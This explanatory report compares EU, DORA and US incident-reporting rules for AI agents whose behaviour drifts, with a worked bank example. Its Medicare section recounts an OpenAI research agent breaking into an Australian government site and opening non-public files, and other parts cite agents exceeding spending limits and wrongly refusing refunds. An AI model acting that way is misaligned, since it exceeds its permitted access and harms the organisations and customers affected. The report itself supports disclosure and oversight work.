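The people affected need to be told if they have lost something or can do something about it. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer €12, that customer may never ask again. DORA requires firms to inform clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests. The bank's notification work includes finding the 500 customers a day who get an extra wrong answer.

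The compliance department decides whether to tell the regulator, and the engineer supplies the facts. The regulator may have to be told before the customers are. For instance, if a bank's agent sends one customer's account history to another, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, normally gives the bank 72 hours to report the breach to the data protection authority.

### Three reporting rules

The table summarises Article 73 of the AI Act, DORA with its supplementary regulations, and the US rules on reporting faults in medical devices.

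| | EU AI Act | DORA | US medical device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Bank, insurer or other financial firm | Manufacturer |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | Incident that affects a critical service and passes two of six thresholds, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses | Death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again |
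| First report | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| Follow-up | Full report, if the first was incomplete | Update within 72 hours, final report within a month of the latest update | New information within a further 30 days |

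DORA has applied since January 2025, and the US rules are older. Of the three, only the AI Act's rule has yet to take practical effect. The European Commission's draft guidance gave it a start date of August 2026, but was published before the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than expected.

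Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it starts when the rules for those systems do. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, that date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

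A fee-refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is. If the credit agent became less accurate and began to reject applicants because of a disability, its provider might have 15 days to report the decline in capability. The provider would have nothing to report if the agent only ignored an internal rule about how long to wait before replying.

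None of these rules makes reporting depend on the class of drift. The clearest example is the US device rules, which define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a program that reads scans starts to miss tumours, the manufacturer may have to report it even if no patient has been harmed. An agent that opens a patient's file without permission has broken a rule but hasn't caused the kind of injury the device rules cover. Privacy law may well apply, however.

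The EU's medical device regulation comes closest to requiring reports of drift itself. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could make the device's risks unacceptable. They measure the increase against a rate they specified in advance, much like a baseline.

### The bank's three changes under DORA

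The bank's lawyers would first have to decide whether a gradual fall in accuracy counts as an incident. DORA's general definition covers events that compromise the security of a firm's systems, which doesn't obviously include wrong answers about card fees. Its definition of payment-related incidents is wider, requiring only an adverse effect on payment data or services. The bank must also decide whether fee disputes belong to a critical service. Suppose the answer to both questions is yes.

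The six thresholds cover the customers and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost. The table applies the three most relevant ones to a bank whose customers all live in one country. For the longer replies, it uses the earlier case in which another program can't find the decision and no dispute closes.

| Threshold | Excess refunds | Extra wrong answers | Longer replies |
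|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of an average day's transactions | Not for 250 days | On the third day | After 2.4 hours |
| Longer than 24 hours, or 2 hours of downtime | Yes, after a day | Yes, after a day | Yes, after 2 hours |
| Cost above €100,000 | Not for 833 days | After 17 days, at €12 each | Unknown |
| Major incident? | No | Yes, between day 3 and day 17 | Yes, after 2.4 hours |

The first row assumes that each dispute counts as a transaction and that the bank adds up every affected dispute since the fault began. If the regulator disagrees about wrong answers, reporting depends on the cost threshold. That threshold includes losses the bank can already foresee, so the bank may have to report before day 17. It also includes compensation to customers, which gives banks an odd incentive not to look for their wrong refusals, since they would then have less compensation to count.

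The change initially rated P1 isn't reportable, but the fall in accuracy, initially rated P2, probably is. The longer replies were initially rated P4 and could require a report the same day. If no program reads their first line, they meet none of the reporting thresholds.

Read literally, these thresholds could require the bank to report a loss of €120 a day as a major incident. If the excess refunds affected customers in two EU countries, they would meet the thresholds for both geographical spread and duration. A successful malicious intrusion into a critical service can count as major without meeting two thresholds, but the bank's own agent exceeding its limit is not such an intrusion.

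### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

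The dates below come mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by now | 54 |
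| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs, so some of the first 54 days may have been hard to avoid, but the next 29 are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his conclusion that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself.

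OpenAI sent its email to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A company that runs agents should therefore find out in advance whom to contact at the organisations its agents deal with, and ask for confirmation that a person has received the warning.

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. Within two months, the incident had led to a government taskforce, a review by several agencies and plans for a new regulator. The rating may have described the technical damage fairly, but it was a poor guide to who needed to be told.

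The government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though it has not published the full report. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour". If this became law, misaligned behaviour could itself trigger a report, unlike under the EU and US rules above.

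EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date, although some headlines said Australia would make reporting mandatory. The government does intend to go further. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its planned regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027, but nobody has said how many hours or days companies will have to report an incident.

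### A median of 70 days

The Medicare delay was not unusual. Manifold Security, which sells security software for AI, has collected 59 public incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

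This is a vendor's count, and it can't show how long companies usually wait to disclose an incident they know about. The 70 days include any time before the company knew, which was about two-thirds of the delay in the Medicare case. The ledger also leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed, and recent ones that companies were slow to disclose. An incident from September 2026 could be in the 30 October edition only if the company disclosed it within two months. The median for all incidents could therefore be much longer.

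The details companies leave out may matter more to other operators than the delay. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. If the bank reads that another company's agent ignored a spending limit, it needs to know which model version was involved to tell whether its own agent could have the same fault.

### Which interval?

Companies also measure their response times from different starting points. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for incidents in which a language model's output departs from what the operator intends without producing an error message. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, dated August 2026, is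 not an IETF standard and expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

The draft separates the moments in the table, which incident reports often fail to distinguish. The times are invented to illustrate the bank's excess refunds.

| Moment | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Behaviour first changes | Monday 09:00, the shortened prompt goes live |
| Detection | A monitor produces a signal | Wednesday 22:00, a log search flags a refund |
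| Notification | A responsible person learns of it | Thursday 08:00, an engineer reads the alert |
| Routing | The case reaches whoever will respond | Thursday 08:20 |
| Confirmation | Someone decides that it is a real incident, and of what class | Thursday 09:00 |
| Mitigation | A change reduces the effect on users | Thursday 09:10, the payment tool enforces the limit |
| Recovery | Behaviour is as intended again | Friday 15:00, the restored prompt works |
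| Reversion | The operator removes the temporary measures | Not applicable, since the bank keeps the limit |
| Closure | The response ends | The following Friday |

Diagnosis has no fixed place in this order, because an operator may find the cause early, late or never. The draft also lists publishing a postmortem, which often happens after closure.

The bank could accurately report that it dealt with this incident in 70 minutes (notification to mitigation), 31 hours (notification to recovery) or 102 hours (departure to recovery). Companies use the abbreviation MTTR for several such intervals, because the R can mean repair, recover, restore, resolve or respond. The draft therefore names each interval by its endpoints. If the operator doesn't know when the behaviour first changed, it should report any interval measured from that change as undetermined, not zero.

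Even with the same endpoints, Gaikwad warns, values from different operators are not comparable. Part of the reason is that operators learn of incidents in different ways, and some have slower approval procedures than others. The larger problem is that an average covers only the incidents an operator notices. Suppose one bank has ten incidents, of which eight are obvious and take an hour to fix, and two are subtle and take 50 hours. Its average is

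(8 × 1 + 2 × 50) ÷ 10 = 10.8 hours

If a second bank has the same ten incidents but never notices the subtle ones, its average is one hour, so the bank with worse monitoring looks almost eleven times as fast. The draft recommends that each operator estimate the share of its incidents it notices, and requires any operator without an estimate to say so.

The draft's vocabulary has no term for the moment when the operator tells its customers, the people affected or a regulator. An operator that adopted the vocabulary would need to add at least one to record OpenAI's 29 days of silence as an interval.

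### How sure to be before telling anyone

Early notice may allow the recipient to stop the harm. Services Australia took its site offline the day it confirmed the flaw, so with earlier notice it could probably have done so in August. Until the site went offline, anyone else could have found the same way in.

Early warnings also produce false alarms, and recipients need time to check them. Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to confirm a true report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If most of those warnings had been wrong, the recipients could have developed alert fatigue. Gaikwad's draft includes a measure of the share of reported problems that turn out to be real incidents, which a company could track for the warnings it sends.

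The reporting rules partly solve this problem by separating the first notice from the explanation. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and DORA calls for updates. The bank can do the same in private messages by stating what it has seen, what it suspects and when it will write again. If the warning proves mistaken, the bank should say so plainly.

If OpenAI had announced the Medicare breach before the site went offline, the news could have drawn attackers to an unfixed flaw. The minister's staff were worried about early publication, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. That is reasonable for a few days, but an open-ended veto would let an embarrassed organisation keep a fault hidden. A fixed publication date, extended only if the repair needs more time, avoids both problems. Jack Nelson, a security chief at the software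 company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers often means telling a product's users before the public.

How sure the bank must be before it reports a fault should therefore depend on whom it is telling. It can tell its model provider about a suspicion, because a mistaken report does little harm. It should tell the smaller lender once it has reproduced the fault or found it in the lender's logs, or sooner if harm is spreading. It should tell customers once it knows who they are and what they are owed, or sooner if they need to act at once to protect themselves. The law sets the deadline for telling the regulator, and under DORA that deadline may pass while the bank is sure only that its customers have a problem.

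Companies will be slower to send incomplete reports if early mistakes can count against them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which may help. The protection would have to cover honest errors in a first report, or lawyers will keep advising clients to wait for the facts.
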